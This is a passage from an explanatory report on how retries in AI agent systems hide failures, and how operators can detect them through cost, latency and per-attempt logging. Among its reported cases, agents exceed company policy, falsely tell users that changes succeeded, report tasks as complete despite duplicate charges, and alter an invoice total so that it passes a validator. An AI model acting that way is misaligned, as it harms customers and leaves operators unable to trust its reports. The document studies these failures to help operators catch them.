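A validation loop that relied on all three signs would accept two-thirds of the failed runs, whatever its retry cap, so f in the formula is 0.67. Even if it also accepted all 41,827 of the 12 models' successful runs, only 44% of the runs it accepted would be correct. Li and colleagues chose these checks to be weak, and several of the models were poor, so a careful operator with a good model would do better. But the checks are close to those of a system that retries only after a crash or an error.

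In one of the failures, a customer asks an insurance company's AI agent for more time to pay. The company's policy allows customers like her two payment arrangements in 12 months. The agent looks up her history and finds that she has already had two, but it grants a third anyway, marks the support ticket as solved and tells her the new due date. Every tool call worked, so no error could have triggered a retry.

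In another, an employee asks for wider access to an internal program. The agent's call returns an error because he already has a lower level of access, which the agent should have removed first. The agent then tells him that it has updated his access and ends the conversation. An automatic retry wouldn't have helped either, because the same call would have returned the same error.

Calls that worked but made the wrong change account for fewer failures than unresolved tool problems. Li and colleagues gave each failed run one main label. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures were labelled as tool errors or failed lookups from which the agent didn't recover, and 10.3% as wrong changes. The labelling rule favours the larger group, because a run with an unresolved tool problem gets that label whatever else went wrong. The figures are consistent with the table because the error often comes in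 the middle of a run, and the last tool response looks fine.

Rejecting every run that contains an error would probably catch many failures, but it would also reject good work. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run and still succeeded in two-thirds of its runs, so it presumably recovered from many of those errors. It would be better to check whether the agent resolved each error, but that is much harder to automate.

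The benchmark's own grader, which compares the databases with the correct final state, did find these failures. In 77.6% of failed runs a field had the wrong value, in 43.3% the agent had made a change it shouldn't have, and in 25.4% a required change was missing. Some runs had more than one fault. But the grader checks the agent's last message on only 30 tasks, so on the others an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false, and still pass.

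## When is a success after retries as good as a first-attempt success?

If the firm finds a validator that catches every wrong record, retries are easy to defend. The accounts department receives only the system's final result, and a correct entry is worth the same whether the agent produced it on the first attempt or the third. On this view, the agent, the validator and the retries form one system, and its success rate is the 93.6% on the dashboard.

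Retries help most when a job needs several correct results. If the firm has to enter eight invoices correctly before closing its books for the day, the system succeeds 59% of the time with retries (0.936⁸), but would succeed only 1.7% of the time with one attempt per invoice (0.6⁸). Switching off retries would make the records easier to interpret, but it would also make the agent nearly useless for jobs like this.

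The argument depends on four conditions:

- The validator never accepts a wrong result.
- Attempts don't all fail for the same reason.
- A failed attempt leaves nothing behind, either in the model's input or in the outside world.
- The delay and expense are acceptable.

Brooker's exception for simple, well-checked tasks depends on much the same conditions. When one of them isn't met, the system can be far less dependable than its success rate suggests. With the validator that accepts a fifth of wrong records, the firm's chance of getting eight good entries in a row is 28%, not the roughly 75% you would calculate from the dashboard.

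### Failures with a shared cause

Retries don't help the consistent agent, which gets the same 600 invoices right every time. Its chance of eight correct entries stays at 1.7%, and the firm pays for two extra attempts on every invoice it gets wrong.

Most systems have failures of both kinds. An agent that misreads a smudged digit may read it correctly next time, but one that lacks permission to open the supplier database will fail however often it tries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends retrying when an outside observation has added evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed. This rule makes sense for an agent working from a false premise, which it is likely to repeat, but it is too strict for chance errors. The invoice agent's second attempt raises the success rate by 24 percentage points without any new evidence.

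Useful feedback can make a retry more likely to succeed than the first attempt was. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested two small models that write programs for a robot, and reset the scene before every retry. The models recovered from 85.3% of 252 initial failures within five retries when given short, template-based feedback, compared with 68.3% with plain resampling.

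However, the models did about as well with feedback from a different episode, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from general advice about the task. In a separate test, giving the model this kind of advice from the start gave a similar overall success rate with fewer tokens per solved episode. If retries work well because of the feedback, an operator might do better to put the advice in the original prompt.

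### What a failed attempt leaves in the context

A model's context is the text it receives as input, including its instructions, earlier actions and their results. If an agent retries in the same conversation, its failed attempt is part of that input. *Why Retrying Fails*, published in May 2026, uses a mathematical model, the Context-Contaminated Restart Model, to describe how this could harm the new attempt.

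In this model, an attempt is a chain of T tool calls and succeeds only if every call does. Each call in a clean context fails with probability ε₀, so the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failed attempt, the error rate per call rises to ε₁ and the chance of success falls to p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. Further failures don't make it any worse. With a cap of n attempts, the task fails only if the clean attempt and all n − 1 contaminated attempts fail:

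eventual success rate = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(n−1)

Suppose the invoice agent's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after a failure. The chance of success within three attempts is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 85.6%, instead of 93.6%. The chance of entering eight invoices correctly drops from 59% to 29%. To reach an eventual success rate of 99%, the agent would need nine attempts rather than six. If an attempt consists of ten calls, the error rate per call has to rise only from 5.0% to 8.8% to lower the attempt's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4.

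The number of attempts needed grows without limit as p₁ approaches zero. Clearing the context before each retry always helps in this model, but that follows directly from the assumption that contamination lowers the chance of success.

Two other results are less useful. One is a lower limit on the number of attempts any strategy needs, which comes out below zero for the invoice agent and a 99% target. The other is a formula for the best chain length when the total number of calls is fixed. This formula doesn't follow from the success formula, under which shorter chains always do better because each attempt is more likely to succeed and the same number of calls allows more attempts.

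There is little evidence that real agents behave this way. A simulation of 30,000 runs matched the success formula to within 0.3 percentage points, but this only checks the algebra. The real data come from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The restart model gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, but a near-perfect fit was inevitable because the model had one adjustable number and only one result to match.

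Differences in task difficulty explain Verdent's results equally well. An agent that could never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solved each of the others on 93.7% of attempts would get the same two scores without any contamination. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't say that they shared a context.

*Why Retrying Fails* also gives figures for two agents that started afresh on each attempt. Both fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts. Within five attempts, USEagent solved 49.5% of its tasks, compared with a predicted 86.7%, and OpenHands solved 44.1%, compared with 79.0%. The paper attributes these gaps to differences in task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's shortfall.

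To separate contamination from difficulty, researchers have to keep the task the same and change what the model sees. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context, and that showing them only the most recent turns helped. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises that research and notes that the effect disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. Current reasoning models may therefore be less vulnerable.

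Small models seem to get stuck on their own mistakes. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), coding models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) did better by starting again from the original request than by repairing a failed program. When shown the failed program, they tended to make small edits instead of trying another approach.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a failed call affects the next choice of action in six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the context contained the failure. Most of the increase came from having the call's own text in the context. Rewording the error message or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls made little difference.

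Clearing the context didn't solve the problem. When Gumaan let one of the models work freely on 24 tasks, 80% of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier failures if the software deleted each failure from the context, compared with 31% if the software left them in. Random sampling was turned off, so the model chose the same wrong action whenever it received the same input. A clean restart therefore needs either some randomness or a change to the input to avoid repeating a failure.

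In tests of larger models, starting again after a fault worked better than continuing. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on tasks that an open model, Qwen3 30B, normally completes. One temporary fault, such as a timeout or a garbled reply, interrupted each run. When the fault came early, the agent finished correctly in 91 of 120 runs if it continued in the same conversation with an error notice, and in 112 of 120 if it started again, which matches its success rate without a fault. The gap was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which finished correctly in 29 of 48 runs after continuing and 43 of 48 after restarting.

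The advantage was smaller when the fault came late. After late faults on the model's side, both methods succeeded in 56 of 60 runs. Restarting also reset the tools to their original state, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the context. Panigrahy and colleagues could reset everything because their tools were simulated. A firm can't do the same with an email it has sent or a customer it has charged.

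### When the action has already happened

Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if a connection breaks partway through an exchange, the sender may not know whether the request succeeded. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer. The service makes the charge, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, tries again and charges the customer a second time. The log shows one failure followed by one success, although both attempts succeeded.

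*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, published in August 2026, tested a remedy on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to create a customer record, mark the customer as active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded.

The simulator introduced four kinds of fault: timeouts after a request was sent, updates that were slow to appear, partly completed actions, and conflicts with other changes. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at the medium level and 35% at the high level. The other faults also became more common with each level.

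One version of the agent retried immediately after an error. The other checked the state of the records first and retried only if the action hadn't taken effect. Both versions used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and allowed one retry per operation. The researchers ran each version 25 times on each task at each fault level, or 300 runs in all.

| Task and fault level | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, check first |
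| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

On the invoice task at the high fault level, the agent that retried immediately succeeded in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76% of them. An operator who looked only at the success rate would have missed nearly all the damage. Even the agent that checked first duplicated actions in a fifth of the high-fault runs on the customer task, where its success rate was perfect. Those runs may have counted as successes because the task's written definition of success covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

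Checking first lowered the duplicate rate in all six rows. The paper calls the reduction significant throughout, but by its own calculations the results for the customer task at the low and medium levels narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The improvement in success was significant only for the customer task at the high level. The comparison also favours checking, because the other agent was told not to look at the records before retrying.

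In a separate run of the customer task at the medium fault level, the researchers tried a third version, which checked the records after an unclear error but never retried. It succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for retrying immediately. Most of the improvement apparently came from the check, perhaps because each retry created another chance for a fault.

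### Making a repeated request harmless

Some operations are naturally safe to repeat. Marking an invoice as "recorded" twice has the same effect as doing it once, a property programmers call idempotence. Sending a message or making a payment doesn't have this property, but an idempotency key can provide it. The agent's software attaches the key, a unique label, to the request and reuses it for every retry. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the saved result instead of acting again.

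According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the first result for each key, even a server error, and returns it when the request is repeated with that key. The key makes a retry safe but doesn't ensure that it succeeds. If a refund request ended in a saved error, repeating it with the same key will only return that error, and the agent has to find out what happened before it tries a new key.

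The label must also stay the same across retries. The recipe in *Verified Tool Calls* computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, and the content and time period of the request. If the model rewords a message before resending it, or the retry falls in the next period, the label changes and no longer protects the retry. Creating the label once for each intended action and storing it would be safer.

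Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested both remedies with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The 25,930 runs used six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment. When a service had acted but its reply got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models did so in 18%. Most of the instructions included a reminder that every action should happen exactly once. Without it, the models made more duplicates, especially the weaker ones.

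Checking was much less effective when the first request was still on its way, and the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of those runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, they duplicated the action in 74% of runs, because no error had prompted them to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. When a request times out, it may be lost or still on its way. Until it arrives, every check shows that nothing has happened, so the agent can't tell which is true. An agent that is certain to finish the job when a request is lost must eventually resend it. If the original is only late, but late enough, the agent will resend it too, and the service will act twice.

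Waiting helps if the operator knows the longest possible delay. When late requests always arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, only 84% of runs were fully correct even after waiting an hour.

Keys worked better, cutting the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4% when every service accepted them. Agents resent a late request with its original key in 432 cases, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

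Automatic retries that the model couldn't see cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software resent requests before the model could check. A client library that silently retries a request for text usually wastes only money, but the same policy applied to a payment tool can charge a customer twice. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicate actions.

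Agents made fewer duplicates when they couldn't check whether an action had gone through. The duplicate rate was 13% in those cases, compared with about 30% for unprotected actions that they could look up. When they couldn't check, the strongest models usually asked a simulated human operator. A check that misses delayed requests can lead an agent to repeat an action when it should have asked for help.

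### Four jobs compared

The same retry policy can be appropriate for one job and dangerous for another.

| Job | Does the check catch every wrong result? | Could another attempt succeed? | Does a failed attempt leave nothing behind? | Can the user wait? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof search | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Often, unless the proof is beyond the model | Yes, with a fresh context | Usually |
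| Code change with tests | Only for faults that the tests cover | Often | Yes, with a fresh context and copy of the code | Usually |
| Refund | It can confirm the payment, but not always that the customer was entitled to it | After a temporary fault, but not after a valid refusal | Only if the service prevents duplicates | Often for minutes |
| Live phone call | Not once the agent has spoken | Often | No, because the caller has heard it | For a few seconds |

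The proof search comes closest to meeting all four conditions, so a proof found on the 200th attempt is as good as one found on the first.

A code change that passes on the third attempt is as good as one that passes on the first only if the tests are thorough. When tests are weak, changes that pass on later attempts are wrong more often, so they deserve closer review. The software running the attempts should also restore the original files before each one, because an edit left over from an earlier attempt could help a bad change pass or make a good one fail.

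A refund request needs a unique key from the first attempt, so that the agent can safely resend it with the same key if the reply gets lost. If the agent gets a saved error, it should look up the refund and pass the case to a person if the outcome is still unclear. The key doesn't prevent a refund that the firm should never have approved, so the agent still has to check first that the customer is entitled to one.

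On a phone call, an agent can retry a database search or discard a draft answer before the caller hears anything. But if each attempt takes four seconds, an answer that needs three attempts comes after 12 seconds of silence. Once the agent has wrongly told a caller that her payment isn't due until Friday, a second attempt can only correct the mistake, and she may have hung up by then.

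## What do cost and latency reveal about hidden failures?

Every attempt takes time and uses tokens, whether or not anyone logs it, so an operator can often detect hidden failures from costs and response times. For example, a caller may wait 12 seconds for an answer because two attempts failed first, even if the records show only a success.

### The price of a success

Every task gets a first attempt. It gets a second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − p, a third only if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − p)², and so on up to the cap of n. Adding these up gives the average number of attempts per task:

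mean attempts = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

For the invoice agent with a cap of three, this is 0.936 / 0.6, or 1.56, which matches the 1,560 attempts at 1,000 invoices.

If every attempt costs the same amount c, the average spending per task is c times the mean number of attempts. Dividing that by the eventual success rate, 1 − (1 − p)^n, cancels everything that involves the cap:

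cost per successful task = c / p

At 10 cents an attempt, the firm spends $156 on 936 successes, or 16.7 cents each. A higher cap on attempts would produce more successes at the same average cost per success.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare language models. It estimates p for each problem from many runs of a model. The ratio is infinite if the model never succeeds, so the paper also estimates what a human expert would charge and uses the lower figure.

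The formula assumes a perfect validator. With the validator that accepts a fifth of wrong records, fewer rejections mean fewer attempts, so the firm seems to pay only 14.7 cents per success, but it still pays 16.7 cents per correct entry. A weak validator therefore makes the system look cheaper as well as more successful. Cost and latency reveal only the failures that the validator catches. If an update made the agent pick the wrong supplier more often and the validator didn't check suppliers, neither figure would change.

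The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Take the earlier mix of half easy (p = 0.9) and half hard (p = 0.1) invoices, but with a perfect validator. The first attempts at 1,000 invoices produce 500 successes at 20 cents each. The second attempts, mostly at hard invoices, produce 90 more at 56 cents each, and the third attempts produce 45 at 91 cents each. These retries raise the average cost per success from 20 to 30 cents, although the agent is no worse.

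Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, proves that when tasks vary in difficulty, retries never lower the cost per completed task and usually raise it. To measure the effect, Huang reordered each task's existing benchmark runs and stopped each sequence at the first verified success or at a cap on attempts. For one configuration of the coding agent OpenHands, raising the cap from one attempt to four increased the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completion from about $0.70 to $1.32. These figures imply that the additional completions cost nearly $5 each, about seven times as much as those from the first attempt.

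### A decline the success rate hides

When the invoice agent is limited to five attempts per invoice, a software update that lowers its chance of success per attempt from 0.9 to 0.6 barely changes the eventual success rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 invoices at different stages, assuming that all invoices are equally hard and the validator makes no mistakes.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | Eventual success rate | Final failures | Attempts | Change in attempts |
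| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 99.999% | 0.01 | 1,111 | |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 0.3 | 1,250 | +12% |
| 0.7 | 99.76% | 2.4 | 1,425 | +28% |
| 0.6 | 98.98% | 10.2 | 1,650 | +48% |

The average number of attempts rises from 1.11 to 1.65, and at a constant price per attempt the bill rises by the same 48%.

The failure rate rises about a thousandfold. If the firm handles 1,000 invoices a month, final failures go from about one every eight years to ten a month. A chart of failures would make the decline obvious, even though it would use the same data as the chart of successes.

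Smaller declines are harder to detect from final failures. If p fell to 0.8, the firm would still have only one final failure every three months, but it would make 139 more attempts each month than before. When p is 0.9, the monthly number of attempts typically varies by only about 11 by chance, so the extra attempts would be noticeable long before the failures were.

### Failed attempts often cost more

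The 48% figure is based on the assumption that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. On coding tasks, failures are usually more expensive. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports an average of 697,700 tokens for unresolved tasks and 258,700 for resolved ones. For the agents in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tried to repair bugs that needed changes in several places, failed attempts cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones.

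To allow for this, write c₁ for the cost of a successful attempt and c₀ for the cost of a failed one. There are on average (1 − p) / p failures for every success, so:

cost per successful task = c₁ + c₀ × (1 − p) / p

If failed attempts cost twice as much as successful ones, the decline in the success rate per attempt from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the firm's spending per invoice by 89% instead of 48%, which makes the decline even easier to notice from the bill.

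Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a test of coding over several rounds, found that failing attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing attempts in the same round. It cautions that a difficult starting point may cause both the failure and the extra effort. Some failures also use few tokens because the agent gives up early.

The signal disappears if the accounts leave out failed attempts. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* calculates the cost of a job only from runs that completed it and reports the cost of failures separately, which is a reasonable way to compare tools. But if the firm counted only the cost of the attempt that the validator accepted for each invoice, it would record 10 cents per invoice both before and after the decline.

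### Why the slowest tasks show it first

When attempts run one after another, the total time includes every attempt and any waits between them. Suppose each attempt at an invoice takes 20 seconds and the software waits one second before the first retry, then two, four and eight seconds before the next three, as Temporal does by default. An invoice that succeeds on the first attempt takes 20 seconds, one that needs three attempts takes 63, and one that needs five takes 115.

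| | Before the decline (p = 0.9) | After it (p = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Mean time | 22 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of invoices finish | 41 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Share that take over a minute | 1% | 16% |

The median stays at 20 seconds because more than half of the invoices still succeed on the first attempt, and it wouldn't rise until p fell below 0.5. A firm that tracked only the median would miss the decline, even though the slowest 5% of invoices would take more than twice as long.

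Comparing the median with the slowest times also helps rule out a general slowdown in the model provider's service, which would raise both. If only the slowest times rise, retries are a likely explanation, although a few unusually long invoices could have the same effect.

Running time can be a stronger sign of failure than cost. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs took about four times as long as successful ones but cost only 1.27 times as much. An agent uses few tokens while it waits for a slow program or a timeout.

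Some systems start several attempts at once and keep the first that the validator accepts. Running five attempts in parallel adds little latency, but the firm pays 50 cents per invoice instead of 10 unless the software cancels the rest. An operator who knows the price of a single attempt can therefore tell from the bill that the system made extra attempts.

In this design, neither figure would reveal a decline in p. The firm pays for five attempts whether p is 0.9 or 0.6, and the cost per success rises only from 50.0 to 50.5 cents. To detect the change, the operator has to count how many of the five attempts pass. The average falls from 4.5 to 3.

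### How much cost varies between runs

Rabanser and colleagues include spending in their measurements of reliability. From five runs of each task, they calculate the coefficient of variation (CV) for each resource, which is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. They then average these values over the resources:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

An agent that uses the same resources every time scores 1, and one with an average coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5 scores 0.61. Princeton's *Methodology* page lists cost, time, requests to the model, actions, errors and time per request as resources. The score includes both failed and successful runs.

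Scores were low, especially on GAIA, where agents have to deal with changing web pages. Most models scored even lower on the harder tasks. Newer Claude models took more actions on those tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, averaged about 15 actions on the hardest GAIA tasks, compared with five to eight for most other models.

Retries would lower a system's score on this measure. If every attempt cost the same, the invoice agent with a cap of five would score 0.73 for cost before the hidden decline and 0.55 after it. But a system that always needed five attempts would score a perfect 1, so an operator also has to look at the average cost.

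Princeton's figures mostly reflect variation within single attempts, so they don't isolate this effect. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a similar spread across four runs of a coding agent on each of 500 problems. The most expensive runs of a problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A single invoice for double the usual amount could therefore come from two attempts or one long one. An average over many invoices is much more informative.

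### Cheap attempts and expensive successes

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of the 10,140 runs per model on Thinkingbox-Bench, including the failed ones. They used the lowest suitable prices on 20 September 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. They divided each model's total by its number of successful runs, and separately by the number of tasks it passed in all 20 runs. The cost per attempt in the table is calculated from their totals.

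| Model | Cost per attempt | Pass@1 | Cost per success | Total cost per task passed in all 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.079 | 61.9% | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.086 | 65.4% | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $0.091 | 51.7% | $0.177 | $24.36 |
| Kimi-K3 | $0.139 | 57.4% | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.170 | 58.3% | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.316 | 66.5% | $0.475 | $13.30 |
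| MiniMax-M2.5 | $0.006 | 0.2% | $3.13 | No such tasks |

MiniMax-M2.5's attempts were by far the cheapest, costing about a thirteenth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But it succeeded in only 19 runs, so each success cost about 25 times as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cost per success depends on a model's average success rate, so it doesn't show whether the model is dependable. Kimi-K3 cost less per success than Astra, but Astra's total cost divided by the number of tasks it passed in all 20 runs was little more than a third of Kimi-K3's. Among all 18 models, Astra ranked eighth on cost per success and second on cost per task passed in all 20 runs.

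The last column depends on how many times the researchers ran each task, so it doesn't show what a firm would pay for a dependable result. With one run per task, it would equal the cost per success. Going from 20 runs to 40 would more than double it for most models, because the total cost would double and fewer tasks would have a perfect record. The estimates also exclude the harm done by failures, and a wrong refund could cost far more than the few cents spent on the attempt.

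### What else moves the bill

Cost per task can change for many reasons besides retries. An agent may reason for longer, or its customers may give it harder problems. A longer prompt raises the cost of every request, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* found that an agent's initial input grew by about 8% between its earliest and latest versions.

Agents also usually send the whole conversation history with each request, so requests cost more as the conversation grows. Suppose an attempt takes ten requests and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The first attempt uses 110,000 input tokens. A second attempt in the same conversation uses 310,000, because every request also carries the first attempt. The total is then 420,000, so a bill that almost quadruples could come from a single retry.

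Providers offset some of this cost with caching, which discounts input the model has recently processed. Based on Li and colleagues' averages, GPT-5.4's tokens on Thinkingbox would have cost at least $1,800 at the full input price, compared with an estimated total of $870. A change in how often the cache works could double a bill without changing the agent's success rate.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of an engineer's spending on AI, cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in the agent's tool output. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing information.

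Lower prices can completely hide a decline in reliability. In the invoice example, attempts rise by 48%, but if the price per token fell by a third in the same month, the bill would drop by about 1%. Price cuts of this size are plausible. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest available cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025, though that reflects better models as well as lower prices.

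Switching to a model with cheaper tokens doesn't always lower costs. Qwen3.8-27B's listed input price was less than a sixth of GPT-5.4's, but its attempts cost slightly more because it used about 2.6 times as many tokens per attempt and probably benefited less from caching.

Comparing what different agents cost to run reveals little about their success rates. In *SREGym* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose and repair faults in running software, Codex used the most tokens but succeeded less often than Claude Code. Another agent, Stratus, came within six points of Claude Code's best result with a small fraction of the tokens. Operators should instead compare an agent's costs with its own earlier costs on similar work.

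### Separating the causes

An operator can split the bill into three parts:

cost per task = attempts per task × tokens per attempt × average price per token

The table applies this to the invoice agent, starting from a cost of 11.1 cents per invoice.

| What happened | Attempts per invoice | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Cost per invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1.11 | 20,000 | $5.00 | 11.1 cents |
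| The agent fails more often | 1.65 | 20,000 | $5.00 | 16.5 cents |
| The agent reasons for longer | 1.11 | 29,700 | $5.00 | 16.5 cents |
| The price rises | 1.11 | 20,000 | $7.42 | 16.5 cents |
| The agent fails more often and the price falls | 1.65 | 20,000 | $3.33 | 11.0 cents |

Three very different changes all result in a bill of 16.5 cents, and in the last row the bill is slightly lower despite a serious decline. The number of attempts distinguishes these cases, provided it includes retries in every layer of the software.

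The average price per token depends on the mix of input, output and cached tokens, so the operator should record each type separately. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) uses such records to calculate the actual cost, the cost without the caching discount, and the cost with the same price per token for both models it tested. If the firm's actual cost rises but its cost without the discount doesn't, the cache has probably become less effective. Applying the same price list to every month removes the effect of price changes.

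Average tokens per attempt can also mislead, because failed attempts tend to be longer. If the agent fails more often, the average may rise even though successful attempts are no longer than before. Calculating separate averages for accepted and rejected attempts avoids this problem.

No operator seems to have published a production record that tracks retries and spending together over time. The examples show how large the signal should be under simple assumptions, and the benchmarks show that failed attempts are often expensive, but nobody has shown how early a real firm would notice a decline in reliability by tracking retries and spending.

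Even an accurate count of attempts doesn't show why they increased. The agent may have become worse, the invoices may have become harder, or the validator may have become stricter. The firm can check by keeping a fixed set of old invoices with known correct entries and rerunning the agent on them. If the agent needs more attempts on these invoices with the same validator, that increase isn't due to harder invoices or a stricter validator.

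## How can operators make retries visible?

Operators can infer from high costs and slow responses that an agent is retrying, but not which step failed or why. To find that out, they need software that keeps a separate record of every attempt and never overwrites it.

### One record per attempt

Each record should include the task, the attempt number, the layer that started the attempt (such as the client library, the validation loop or the user) and the reason for the attempt. It should also include the exact model version, the tokens used, the duration and the validation result. If the agent changed anything outside its own software, such as an entry in the accounts, the record should list the change with its idempotency key, if there was one.

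Take the earlier invoice for €1,250, on which the agent misreads an item of €450 as €540. An ordinary log might contain one line for it: "Invoice 417, succeeded, 40,000 tokens, 46 seconds." The attempt records for the same invoice, all with the same model, could look like this:

| Attempt | Layer | Trigger | Tokens | Duration | Verdict | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Validation loop | New invoice | 20,000 | 20 s | Rejected: items add up to €1,340, total is €1,250 | None |
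| 2 | Validation loop | Rejected record | Unknown | 6 s | None (server error) | None |
| 2, resent | Client library | Server error | 20,000 | 20 s | Accepted | Entered €1,340 |

Someone reading only the one-line log would have no reason to check this invoice. The attempt records show that the total went from €1,250 to €1,340 after the rejection, so the model probably changed the total to fit a misread item. They also distinguish the model's failure from the server's. The token count for the failed request is unknown rather than zero, because the provider may have generated a response that never arrived.

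Every layer needs the same task identifier, so the outermost one should create it and pass it down. Otherwise a restarted run looks like a new task on its first attempt. The software should also create a record when each attempt starts and complete it when the attempt ends. If the program crashes in between, the unfinished record still shows that the attempt took place.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

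OpenTelemetry publishes shared names for the data monitoring tools record, so operators don't have to invent all of these fields. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. A trace is a group of related spans.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* cover web requests, including those to model providers. They recommend a new span for each request sent, with a resend count on each repeat. In one example, a server returns two errors and then a valid response. The sender records three spans, and the second and third carry resend counts of 1 and 2.

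The count has several gaps:

- It also rises when a server redirects a request or asks for a login, so a resend isn't always a sign of failure.
- If a networking library gives monitoring tools no way to see each send, the conventions allow a single span for the whole operation, and the early failures disappear.
- If no trace is open when the first request goes out, each resend gets a trace of its own. The harness should therefore open one trace per task before it sends anything.
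- The conventions advise against treating a deliberate cancellation as an error, so an attempt that the harness abandons for being too slow may leave no error behind.

The resend count also covers only repeats made by the networking library. The retry loops in OpenAI's and Anthropic's libraries run on top of such a library, so monitoring tools may record their retries as new requests with no resend count. A request sent after an invoice record is rejected certainly counts as new, because the first request succeeded at the network level.

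The conventions for generative AI are less settled. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the website of the AI-software company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not officially released them there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of fields at the time of the move, has no fields for an attempt number, a layer or a trigger. It does have fields for an evaluation's name, score, label (such as "pass" or "fail") and explanation, which could hold the validator's verdict.

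| Field in the attempt record | What OpenTelemetry provides | What the operator must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task identifier | Trace and conversation identifiers | An identifier that stays the same after a restart |
| Attempt number | Resend count for network requests | A count for rejected outputs and repeated runs |
| Layer | Different spans for requests, model calls, tools and agents | The loop that started the attempt |
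| Trigger | Error type of the previous span | The reason for the new attempt |
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered | |
| Tokens | Input, output, cached and reasoning tokens | |
| Duration | Start and end of the span | |
| Validator's verdict | Evaluation fields | Code that fills them in |
| Actions | Tool name and call identifier, with arguments and results as an option | Whether the action took effect |

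OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for an agent's operations, and operators can add the missing fields to those spans under names they choose. They should also record which version of the conventions they used, since the conventions are still changing.

### Four indicators

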